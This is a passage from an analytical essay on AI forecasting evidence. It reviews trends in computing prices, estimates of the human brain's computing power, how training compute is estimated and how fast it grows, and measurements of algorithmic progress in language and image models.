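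The study's design may also have flattened the curve. Each prompt contained all the information the task needed, and the models had to answer in at most 700 words. Yet the average task in computer and mathematical occupations took a person 20 hours. Much of that time presumably goes into finding information, using software and dealing with other people, which the study leaves out. Mertens and colleagues think the kind of task is a more likely reason for the difference from METR than the other explanations they considered. Leaving the shortest tasks out of METR's data hardly changed its slope, and errors in the reported task times would have to be implausibly large to explain the gap.

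The study also started from tasks that GPT-4 had selected as ones where a language model could save at least 10% of the time, so it does not cover work in general. Its trend spans only five quarters and ends before the models of 2026. It shows that AI improved steadily on these tasks over that period, but the trends AI Impacts studied often ran smoothly for decades before they jumped.

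## Computing power: its price, the brain as a yardstick, and training compute

The price of computing has fallen by more than ten orders of magnitude since the 1940s, and some of the best-known early forecasts of AI relied on that trend. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil estimated how much computing a human brain does, then asked when a machine of that power would become affordable. Later forecasters have focused more on training compute. Both approaches require converting an amount of computing into a cost and that cost into a date, so errors in the price trend carry through to the forecast.

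### The price of computing

AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compares four long-run series. The economist William Nordhaus found that computing per dollar had grown by 55% a year since 1940, or tenfold about every five years. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom used different data and found a tenfold gain every 5.6 years for instructions per second and every 7.7 years for FLOP/s. Rieber and Muehlhauser extended an older series to 2014 and found a tenfold gain every five years, while a table on Wikipedia implied one every four. Nordhaus's growth rate varied over time, from below 30% a year in the 1960s and 1970s to around 80% after 1980. AI Impacts estimated a tenfold gain every four years for the quarter-century before 2015.

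The agreement between the four is weaker evidence than it looks, because two of them use figures that Moravec collected. AI Impacts spent half an hour trying and failing to confirm the latest price in the Wikipedia table, which was less than a tenth of any price it could find elsewhere. The vertical axis of Nordhaus's chart also seems to be wrong by about seven orders of magnitude. This matters little for the trend, because multiplying every price by the same factor shifts a line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope.

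An error of one order of magnitude makes little difference to a trend that spans fourteen, but checking whether the last five years kept to the trend takes much better data. AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing* (2017) concentrated on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips designed for computer graphics that do many simple operations at once. GPUs were the cheapest source of FLOP/s and had become standard in machine learning. The study divided each chip's recommended launch price by its theoretical peak performance, taking both figures mostly from Wikipedia.

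Peak performance is calculated from a chip's design, not measured. Nvidia's K40, for example, has 15 blocks of 64 units. Each unit does two operations per cycle, and the chip runs at 745 million cycles a second, so its peak is 1.43 trillion FLOP/s. Real programs run slower, but AI Impacts assumed that they fall short of the peak by a roughly constant factor, which would again leave the slope unchanged.

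On these figures a tenfold gain took 10 to 16 years, far longer than the four years of the earlier trend. Data from Passmark, a website that runs its own speed tests and lists current prices, gave a similar figure of 12 years. Grace (2017), announcing the result, called the work "this cursed investigation". Some sources reported "FLOPS" without explaining how they measured it, and the same benchmark could give different results in different years. The team found many of its mistakes by investigating unbelievable results, so it warned that any remaining errors probably made the results easier to believe.

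AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) repeated the exercise with two kinds of price: the release price, which the manufacturer recommends at launch, and the active price, which sellers charge later. It had 38,138 active prices for 352 GPUs. It dropped the cheapest 5% in each short period as probable one-off bargains and followed the cheapest remaining chip over time. Active prices should be closer to what ordinary buyers pay, though AI Impacts did not know how they compare with what companies pay for chips in bulk.

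The type of arithmetic mattered more than the type of price. Single precision stores a number in 32 bits. Half precision uses 16, which is accurate enough for much of machine learning. Newer Nvidia chips also have special units that only multiply two numbers and add a third.

| What a dollar buys | Period | Years for a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions per second (Nordhaus) | 1940–2001 | about 5 |
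| FLOP/s (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 1940s–2008 | 7.7 |
| Single-precision FLOP/s, GPU release prices | 2007–2020 | 12.5 |
| Single-precision FLOP/s, GPU active prices | 2011–2020 | 17 |
| Half-precision FLOP/s, GPU active prices | 2015–2020 | 10 |
| Half-precision multiply-and-add, GPU active prices | 2015–2020 | 4.5 |
| FLOP/s, GPUs (Epoch AI) | 2006–2021 | 8.2 |
| Computing power of AI chips (Epoch AI) | since 2023 | 5.8 |

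AI Impacts suspected that half precision had improved faster partly because designers were giving it more of the space on each chip. That share can't keep growing, so some of the gain may be temporary. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) raises a related objection to "Huang's law", the rule of thumb, named after Nvidia's chief executive, that chip performance doubles about every 13 months. The rule mixes figures for 16-bit arithmetic with figures for arithmetic as coarse as 4 bits, which can do less.

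Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* covered 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that price-performance doubled every 2.46 years. This is about twice the rate AI Impacts found using active prices for single precision. The difference shows how much the estimate depends on which chips an analyst includes and which prices they use.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* currently reports a gain of 49% a year since 2023. Unlike the figures above, this measures the computing power bought by the average dollar spent on AI chips. Price-performance barely moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips grew to a majority of new spending. Because nearly all of the gain came from one change of chip generation, it is weak evidence for a yearly rate. When Epoch AI introduced its hardware database, it estimated that leading AI chips were improving by 30% a year, or tenfold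 in nearly nine years.

If the GPU trends in the table continue, computing would take 14 to 51 years to become a thousand times cheaper. The starting price is also uncertain. A later update to AI Impacts' *Current FLOPS prices* (2015) put the price of a billion FLOP/s at between $0.03 and $3 in November 2017, so a machine with 10^15 FLOP/s would have cost between $30,000 and $3 million.

### The brain as a yardstick

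The human brain has about 10^11 neurons, which signal to one another with electrical pulses called spikes. A spike passes from one neuron to others at junctions called synapses. Nobody knows how much arithmetic a neuron's behaviour amounts to, so AI Impacts began by counting the signals, which is easier.

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* borrows a test for supercomputers. The machine searches through a huge random network, and its score is the number of links it follows per second, or traversed edges per second (TEPS). In the brain the links are synapses, and AI Impacts treats each spike that crosses one as a single traversal:

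TEPS = number of synapses × average spikes per second

Multiplying the brain's estimated 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses by 0.1 to 2 spikes a second gives 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 traversed edges per second (TEPS). The best supercomputer in the November 2014 rankings reached 0.23 × 10^14 TEPS, near the bottom of that range. Matching the brain's estimated TEPS would have cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour at the time. AI Impacts guessed that the price would fall below $100 an hour within seven to fourteen years, though it called this highly uncertain.

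AI Impacts chose to measure communication because large computers often use more resources to move information than to process it, and the brain also uses much of its energy and mass to send signals. But the estimate leaves out everything that happens inside a neuron. It also assumes that a spike carries no more information than one step of the search, and that neurons that fire often have about as many synapses as those that fire rarely. The networks in the supercomputer test average 32 links per node, compared with several thousand per neuron.

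AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* converts this result into FLOP/s. Eight supercomputers each achieved around 1.9 billion TEPS per trillion FLOP/s. If the brain had the same ratio, it would perform between 0.9 × 10^16 and 34 × 10^16 FLOP/s. AI Impacts had not investigated whether brains have a similar ratio, and there is no obvious reason why they should.

The most thorough attempt to estimate the brain's FLOP/s directly is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020). Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training who was then at Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts to work out how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any mental task a brain can do, given the right software. The minimum could be lower, since a more efficient design than the brain's might need fewer.

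Carlsmith put most weight on what he called the mechanistic method, which adds up the computation needed to model the brain's signals. His summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), estimates that 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, at 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, handle 10^13 to 10^15 spikes a second. He allows 1 to 100 FLOP for the effect of each spike, which makes 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Deciding when each neuron fires might take another 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, which for 10^11 neurons again comes to between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s. He thinks learning probably fits within the same range, and that the brain's other kinds of signal add little because they are slower, rarer or less precise.

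The functional method starts with a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, and scales up to the whole brain. For the visual cortex, Carlsmith used an image-recognition network that needs 10^9 FLOP per picture. At ten pictures a second, roughly the human rate, this is 10^10 FLOP/s. In his middle case he multiplied by 100, because the network isn't as good as a person, and assumed the task occupies 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain. This gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. He calls the assumptions behind this estimate "very made-up".

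| Carlsmith's method | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|
| Mechanistic | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Functional, from the visual cortex | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Functional, from Moravec's estimate for the retina | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Functional, from neural networks that imitate the retina | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Limit, from the brain's energy use | at most about 7 × 10^21 |
| Communication, from AI Impacts' TEPS figure | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

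The limit method relies on a law of physics that sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which limits how many ordinary operations per second an ideal computer could do with the same supply. This isn't a strict upper bound, because the brain may not erase information the way computers do. Overall, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed.

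Published estimates range much more widely, from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s, according to AI Impacts. Much of this range comes from disagreement about how closely a computer would have to copy the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates are 10^18 for a network of spiking neurons, 10^22 for the electrical behaviour of the cells and 10^25 if their chemistry is also included. To choose between these levels, neuroscientists would have to know which details affect what a person can do. They cannot yet reliably measure how a neuron turns its inputs into outputs while an animal is behaving normally, and they often don't know what task a group of cells is performing.

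Even Carlsmith's narrower mechanistic range covers four orders of magnitude, of which one comes from the number of synapses, one from the firing rate and two from the FLOP allowed per spike. Better measurements could shrink the first two, but the FLOP per spike depends on what a model can safely leave out. That choice greatly affects estimates for the retina. Moravec put it at 10^9 operations a second by assuming that it only detects edges and motion, while neural networks that predict its output use 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s.

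At the current rate of price improvement estimated by Epoch AI, four orders of magnitude correspond to 23 years of progress and sixteen to more than 90. But hardware prices no longer seem to be the obstacle to building a machine that matches the brain. Carlsmith noted that a V100 GPU, which cost about $10,000 in 2020, performed up to 10^14 FLOP/s. Ten would have supplied his estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for around $100,000, but nobody had software that could use them to do everything a person does.

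Training a modern AI model takes far more computing than running it once. In one of Carlsmith's examples, an image classifier needs about 10^10 FLOP to label a picture but took 10^19 to train, a billion times more. Forecasters now use brain estimates mainly as one input when making guesses about how much computing it would take to train an advanced system.

### Counting the operations in a training run

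Epoch AI keeps the largest public dataset on training compute, with entries for more than 3,200 machine learning systems going back to 1950. It also keeps a narrower list of "notable" models. According to BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an investor presentation that uses the data, a model qualifies through a record score on a recognised benchmark, more than 1,000 citations, historical importance or significant use. Historical importance is a matter of judgement. Citations depend on a published paper and take years to accumulate, so a new commercial model has to qualify through its benchmark scores or its use.

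Analysts estimate the computing behind a model in two ways. If they know its size and the amount of training data, they count operations:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the network, and tokens are the words or fragments of words that it reads. For each token, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. The network then works backwards through the same connections to find out how to adjust each parameter. This takes about twice as much work again, so the total is 2 × 3 = 6. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI described in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens:

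6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP

If they know the hardware instead, they multiply out what the chips could have done:

training compute ≈ chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips achieve in practice, often around a third. At one-third utilisation, training GPT-3 would have taken about 300 years on one V100, or 11 days on 10,000 of them.

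OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated training compute from GPU time and by counting operations, using both methods where it could. For AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network, five to six days of training on two GPUs gives 0.0058 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for one day), and counting the operations gives 0.0054. The two estimates differ more, at 22 and 31 petaflop/s-days, for an experiment in which a computer searched for good network designs. OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, which is accurate enough for a trend that covers many orders of magnitude.

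For recent commercial models, even the inputs to the calculation are estimates. Epoch AI had better evidence about the hardware used for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 than about its training compute. It estimated that the model was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 half-precision FLOP/s. At one-third utilisation, the low figures give 1 × 10^26 FLOP and the high ones 4.7 × 10^26. Pairing low with low and high with high exaggerates the range somewhat, but the uncertainty is still far larger than for GPT-3.

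### What drives the growth

According to Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* dashboard, the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or doubled every 5.2 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 4x to 6x a year. An earlier edition gave 4x to 5x a year for 2010 to May 2024, so the estimate has been fairly stable.

Training compute equals the money a developer spends multiplied by the computing each dollar buys. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5x a year and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49x a year. Multiplied together, these give 5.2x a year, close to the observed growth in training compute. In orders of magnitude, higher spending accounts for about three-quarters of the growth and cheaper computing for about a quarter. The match is partly luck, because the data behind the performance-per-dollar figure start only in 2023.

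The spending figure includes the effect of longer training, because running the same chips for twice as long costs about twice as much. Comparing AlexNet with the estimates for GPT-4.5 separates that effect from other increases in spending.

| | AlexNet (2012) | GPT-4.5 (2025) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2 | 40,000–100,000 | 2.2–2.4x |
| Days of training | 5–6 | 90–165 | about 1.3x |
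| Peak FLOP/s per chip | 1.6 × 10^12 | 10^15 | 1.7x |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 5 × 10^17 | 1–4.7 × 10^26 | 4.7–5.3x |

The number of chips grew much faster than any other factor. Some of the gain in speed per chip comes from lower precision. Two models are a crude basis for a trend, but the total is close to Epoch AI's figure.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, or grew 2.5x a year. The compute used in the largest training runs grew faster, at 4x to 5x a year. The remaining factor of 1.6 to 2 has to come from elsewhere, such as longer runs or fuller use of the machines, neither of which can grow at that rate for long.

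Epoch AI also estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5x a year, down from about 6x in 2023. If the largest training run keeps growing at 5x a year, its share of new computing power must double every year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that the whole industry would have to expand faster for scaling to continue, when capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

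### "AI and compute" as a forecast

In May 2018 OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. (AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* gives 3.5 months, the figure in OpenAI's first version.) Before 2012, it had doubled about every two years. OpenAI warned that past trends could not show how long the growth would last, but expected that it could continue for "several more years" if companies had enough economic incentive.

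The 3.4-month doubling trend in OpenAI's chart stopped almost at once. The largest model on the chart was AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from October 2017, which used roughly 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. GPT-3 appeared 31 months later and used about twice as much. Had the trend continued, the largest model by then would have used more than 500 times as much as AlphaGo Zero. By July 2025 the trend would have reached about 3 × 10^31 FLOP, about 50,000 times the largest training run Epoch AI knows of.

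OpenAI may have made the growth look faster than it was by choosing well-known results that "used a lot of compute for their time" and gave enough information for an estimate. Its figure for Google's translation system, one of the largest points, also includes a guessed factor of about 32 for extra data. But growth was rapid even without the translation system and AlphaGo Zero. Compute doubled about every four months from AlexNet to the network-design experiment of late 2016, which OpenAI put at 22 petaflop/s-days.

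The growth came from a rapid increase in the number of chips per experiment, which could not continue. From 2012 to 2014, most of the results OpenAI counted had used between one and eight GPUs. Researchers can move from a few chips to hundreds quickly, with better software and a modest budget, but each further doubling costs serious money. Within two months, Carey (2018) argued in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that experiments growing at such a rate would soon become unaffordable.

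OpenAI's own figures support him. It estimated that the hardware for the largest runs cost single-digit millions of dollars and that the world's hardware budget was $1 trillion a year, and concluded that "absolute limits remain far away". But at tenfold growth a year, $5 million becomes $1 trillion in a little over five years, and cheaper chips would have extended that by less than a year.

OpenAI had presented the trend as a reason to prepare for systems far more capable than those of the day. Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, pointed out that the data can also be read as a reason to expect slower progress. If the achievements of those six years took 300,000 times as much computing, then progress is more expensive than it seemed, and it should slow when budgets stop growing so fast.

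Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), estimated training compute the same way as OpenAI but covered a larger sample and a longer period. They found that it doubled every 5.7 months between 2012 and 2022, or grew 4.3x a year, compared with 11.5x a year in OpenAI's trend.

The growth rate still depends on the starting point. Training compute grew 2.8x a year from AlphaGo Zero, the record run of 2017, to Grok 4, and 4.2x a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's trend of fivefold growth a year starts in 2020 and covers only language models, so it leaves out AlphaGo Zero. This makes growth look much faster, but it is a reasonable choice because most developers now scale up language models.

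### Missing figures for the newest models

Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the record holder on a page that also includes polling data from July 2026. At fivefold growth, someone should have trained a model with about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by then. Perhaps nobody did, but it is at least as likely that companies trained larger models and did not publish the figures. The hardware for a larger run exists. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. At one-third utilisation, it could repeat the Grok 4 run in about 12 days.

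The missing models are probably among the largest, so leaving them out biases estimates of recent growth downwards. The gaps are also hard to fill. Estimating the missing compute from the existing trend assumes that the trend has continued, and if analysts estimate it from test scores, they can no longer use the series to study whether more compute leads to better scores. The recent end of the trend line is therefore much less reliable than the part that covers GPT-3.

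Outsiders know somewhat more about whole companies than about single models. OpenAI disclosed the power capacity of its data centres, an estimated 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* says it is unclear whether the disclosure covers the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own products. If it doesn't, including them could raise the estimate by up to about 25%. Ownership can also be a misleading guide to use, because SpaceX rents some of its computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

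Even an exact figure for a company's total computing would not show how much went into training its latest model. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025, but that has to cover research and serving customers as well as training. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 most of OpenAI's computing for research and development went to experiments rather than to the final training runs that produced released models. The training-compute series counts only the final run, so it leaves out most of the computing used to work out how to train the model.

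The largest training run also doesn't always produce the best model. Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February, even though GPT-5 was more capable. A forecaster who looked only at training compute would have concluded that OpenAI had gone backwards. Such cases occur partly because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing.

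## Algorithmic progress: doing the same with less computing

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If one model takes 3 × 10^24 FLOP to reach a certain score, and a year later another reaches it with 10^24 FLOP, progress at that score is 3x a year. If the compute needed halves every eight months, progress is about 2.8x a year. Better training data also reduces the compute needed, so some researchers prefer the term "software progress".

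Gains in efficiency are harder to measure than training compute, which can be estimated for one model at a time. Measuring a gain usually requires a comparison with a model that was never trained. For example, nobody in 2012 trained a network large enough to match a 2023 model, so researchers have to estimate how much compute that would have taken.

### Six domains in 2013

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) was an early attempt to measure algorithmic progress, written while Grace was a visiting fellow at MIRI. It covers Boolean satisfiability (finding values that make a logical formula true), game playing, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning. Grace estimated software's contribution by subtracting a rough estimate of faster hardware's contribution from total progress.

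Chess programs gained about 50 rating points a year over four decades, and Go programs gained about one stone of handicap a year over three. Hardware seemed to explain roughly half of the improvement in both games and in physics simulations, though the chess estimates were very noisy. Hardware's share of the progress in factoring was unclear. The record grew by 5.5 digits a year over two decades, but computing power grew ten-thousandfold in that time.

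Grace concluded that gains from algorithms had been 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware, or a third to a half of the total. The rate of improvement varied widely between types of problem. Satisfiability programs improved by only 5% to 15% a year in competitions, while some programs for mixed integer programming, a common type of optimisation problem, roughly doubled in speed every year.

Some of the spread comes from how the problems were chosen. People write about algorithms that have improved a lot, which is why the optimisation programs had attracted attention. In satisfiability, surveys with problems chosen afterwards showed much faster progress than the competitions did. Grace therefore advised readers to treat many of her figures as optimistic. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeats her conclusion "with low confidence" and notes that machine learning had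 sped up since.

Machine learning was also the domain where her measure worked worst. Accuracy had risen by fewer and fewer percentage points, but a point gained above 90% can be worth more than one gained at 30%. Later researchers avoided this problem by fixing a score and measuring the computing needed to reach it.

### Image recognition, then language

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown measured algorithmic progress in image recognition. They rebuilt 15 popular open-source models and compared the compute each needed to match AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition. The compute required fell 44-fold in about seven years, halving every 16 months. They pointed out that gains in hardware and algorithms multiply, so forecasters need to track both. They also suggested that if efficiency doubled only every five years, it would indicate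 a meaningful slowdown in algorithmic progress.

In *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, Epoch AI objects that the answer depends on the score one chooses. An old network can reach an easy score with a little more compute, so newer algorithms appear to have saved little. To reach a hard score, it might need an almost unlimited amount, so nearly all the progress is attributed to algorithms. Erdil and Besiroglu later estimated, also for image recognition, that the compute needed halved every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months, according to Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). Over ten years, a halving time of 16 months gives a 180-fold gain, and one of nine months gives about 10,000-fold.

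The standard figure for language models comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 5 to 14 months, which means the compute needed fell by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year. They used over 200 evaluations of how well models from 2012 to 2023 predicted the next word in two collections of text, and fitted a formula relating performance to model size, the amount of training data and the date. Growth in compute still contributed more to overall improvement than better algorithms did.

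The formula wrongly treats all developers as equally skilled at any given date. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an opinion piece by one of the people behind the 2024 estimate, reports Parker Whitfill's argument that this could bias the estimated growth rate in either direction, and that the true rate might be up to nine times slower. The author calls this argument potentially "quite devastating". With updated data, the confidence interval widened to between 1.5x and 64x a year.

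### Estimates since 2025

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced word prediction with a single capability score for each model, which they computed from results on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that

C = k × ln F + b

where C is the capability score and F is training compute. The slope k is the capability gained from more compute, and b reflects the quality of the algorithms and data.

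To estimate k, they needed models that differed in compute but shared a training method. They had enough data for three such families, all made by Meta, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. Once k is fixed, a model's score and training compute determine its b, and among the most capable models b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same rise from compute alone, a developer would have to multiply it by

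e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 5.9

which gives the central estimate of 6x a year.

Because k is in the exponent, small differences in it change the estimate a lot. The LLaMA 2 family has a k of 0.20, which implies a gain of 4x a year, while LLaMA 3.1 has a k of 0.12, which implies 20x. A lower k means that compute adds less capability, so under the formula more of the observed progress must come from algorithms. The researchers could not explain why LLaMA 3.1 was so different and trusted it less, but saw no strong reason to leave it out. The 6x estimate depends on slopes from twelve models, all from one company, and the confidence intervals across the three families run from 1x to 50x.

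MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly other developers can reduce the training compute needed to reproduce an existing capability. It uses models from 2023 to 2025 and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of a dozen levels on the index, the author selected the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them, and fitted a line to their training compute over time. The median rate of decline was 16x a year, and the weighted average was 57x, which the author rounds to 60x.

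The higher figure, a weighted average of 57x, depends heavily on one score level. According to the LessWrong version, the compute needed for a score of 45 fell by about 30,000x a year, based on six models released within seven months. Leaving out that level reduces the average to about 25x. The median of 16x hardly depends on such outliers and is the better summary. One critic suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had caused the high result, but withdrew that claim after the author reran the analysis without them and got 44x and the same median.

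Some of the fits rest on very little data. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and around a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated to a year, that is a gain of 5^12, or about 244 million times. The MIRI author does not take the calculated rates at face value, and expects catch-up of about 20x in the next year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

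| Estimate | Performance held fixed | Models from | Gain per year | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* | AlexNet's accuracy | 2012–2019 | 1.7x | none |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Accuracy on ImageNet | 2012 onwards | 2.5x | 1.4x–8x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Next-word prediction | 2012–2023 | 2.8x | 1.8x–5.3x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined score on 38 benchmarks | up to 2025 | 6x | 1x–50x |
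| MIRI | Average of ten benchmarks | 2023–2025 | 16x–60x | 2x–200x |

### Leaders, followers and better data

Algorithmic progress may have accelerated, but the table alone doesn't show this, because the newer estimates also measure different things from the older ones.

Next-word prediction mostly reflects pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of text. Developers now put much of their effort into later stages, such as teaching a model to reason before it answers. Epoch AI lists an estimate that early reasoning models gained roughly a factor of ten in efficiency on science and mathematics tests. The 2024 figure excludes this gain, while the benchmark-based estimates include at least part of it. However, a reasoning model does more computing each time it answers, so comparing training compute alone overstates its efficiency.

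Developers who are catching up know that the goal is achievable, and they may know something about how the leader reached it. They can also use distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of the compute. Since analysts usually count only the small model's own training, this appears as a more than thirtyfold gain in efficiency. But a developer at the frontier has no better model to copy, so distillation doesn't help it reach a level of capability that nobody has reached before.

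For this reason, the Rosetta Stone analysis left out distilled models. Including them lowered the estimate only from 6x to 5x, which suggests that distillation doesn't explain why the estimate is higher than the 2024 figure. But this check is incomplete because companies often don't say which models they have distilled.

Better data may matter more. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, and a gain of 10x a year would make the later model's methods about a million times as efficient. The Epoch AI author finds it hard to explain such a gain by network design, which is not that different between the two, and attributes most of the recent gains to data, which developers filter, generate with other models and aim at the tasks they care about. If those tasks resemble the benchmarks, measured efficiency will rise faster than efficiency at ordinary work. The author still guesses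 that software progress runs at around 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x, but warns that this guess might change from day to day.

### Gains that depend on scale

All these estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. A team led by Hans Gundlach tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training older and newer types of language model, with and without particular innovations, at many levels of compute.

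The most important comparison was between the LSTM, the leading design for language in the mid-2010s, and the Transformer, which replaced it. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP, so thirty times as much compute made its advantage about four times as large. If this pattern continues, the advantage exceeds 10,000-fold at 10^23 FLOP. In the equation above, the Transformer raised k as well as b, so its line is steeper and the gap widens as compute increases.

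For training runs of the size common in 2023, switching from the LSTM to the Transformer accounts for 72% of the gains the researchers measured, on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Tadepalli puts the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at 6,930-fold, or about 2.2x a year. Only a factor of 2.6 of that, or 9% a year, does not depend on scale.

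So much of the progress the other studies measured may have come from bigger budgets. Researchers invented the Transformer in 2017, and developers gained more from it each time they trained a larger model. If spending on training stopped growing, this source of progress would end, even if researchers kept working just as hard. A forecaster who treats growth in compute and algorithmic progress as independent trends would miss this connection.

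I would not put much weight on the exact shares, since the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP (10^17 for LSTMs) and the conclusions concern models 100,000 times larger. The estimates also leave out improvements after pre-training and take the effect of better data from earlier literature. As the Epoch AI author observes, capabilities have recently kept improving without much growth in training compute. Better data explains this more easily than scale does. The Rosetta Stone researchers acknowledge that gains may depend on scale, but they had too little data to test this.

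### The price of a fixed score

Users care more about what a model costs to run than what it cost to train. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) compiled current and past prices for running models on benchmarks. It found that the price of a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering fell by 5x to 10x a year.

Cheaper chips and competition between sellers explain some of the fall. To remove the effect of competition, the researchers looked only at open models, which any company can download and offer. They then divided the fall in those models' prices by the fall in hardware prices, about 1.3x a year, and attributed the remaining 3x a year to algorithms. For one test of graduate-level science questions, the figure was 3.2x, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.5x to 6.8x.

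This is close to the 2024 estimate for language models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares both with a guess of 4x a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and remarks on how well the three match. But one concerns training, another concerns the price of answers, and Amodei's is an informal guess. A developer can even raise training costs to lower running costs, by training a small model for much longer than usual. Tadepalli cites an estimate that cutting the compute per answer tenfold in this way takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute.

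Gundlach and colleagues found that even as old capabilities got cheaper, the price of running frontier models on the benchmarks rose by 3x to 18x a year, because the models were larger and reasoned at greater length.

### Effective compute

Forecasters combine the two trends into effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year. If methods have become three times as efficient since last year, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP is equivalent to one of 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP using last year's methods. Training compute for frontier language models grows about 5x a year, so with algorithmic progress of 3x a year, effective compute grows about 15x a year.

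| Algorithmic gain per year | Growth of effective compute per year | Growth in three years | Time to grow 1,000-fold | Share of growth due to algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | 5x | 125x | 4.3 years | 0% |
| 3x | 15x | about 3,400x | 2.6 years | 41% |
| 6x | 30x | 27,000x | 2.0 years | 53% |
| 50x | 250x | about 16 million | 1.3 years | 71% |

(The shares are on a logarithmic scale.)

The Rosetta Stone analysis gives a range of 1x to 50x a year for algorithmic progress, which means effective compute grows between 5x and 250x a year. After three years, the high estimate of effective compute is 125,000 times the low one, so the full range gives forecasters almost no guidance on how capable models will be in 2029. The date when effective compute reaches a given level varies less, since a thousandfold increase takes between 1.3 and 4.3 years.

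The last column matters if chips, electricity or money run short. If training compute stopped growing, a forecaster who puts algorithmic progress at 3x a year would expect growth in effective compute to slow from 15x to 3x a year, and one who puts it at 50x would expect a slowdown from 250x to 50x. Both forecasts assume that algorithmic gains would continue without larger training runs, which the scaling experiments give some reason to doubt.

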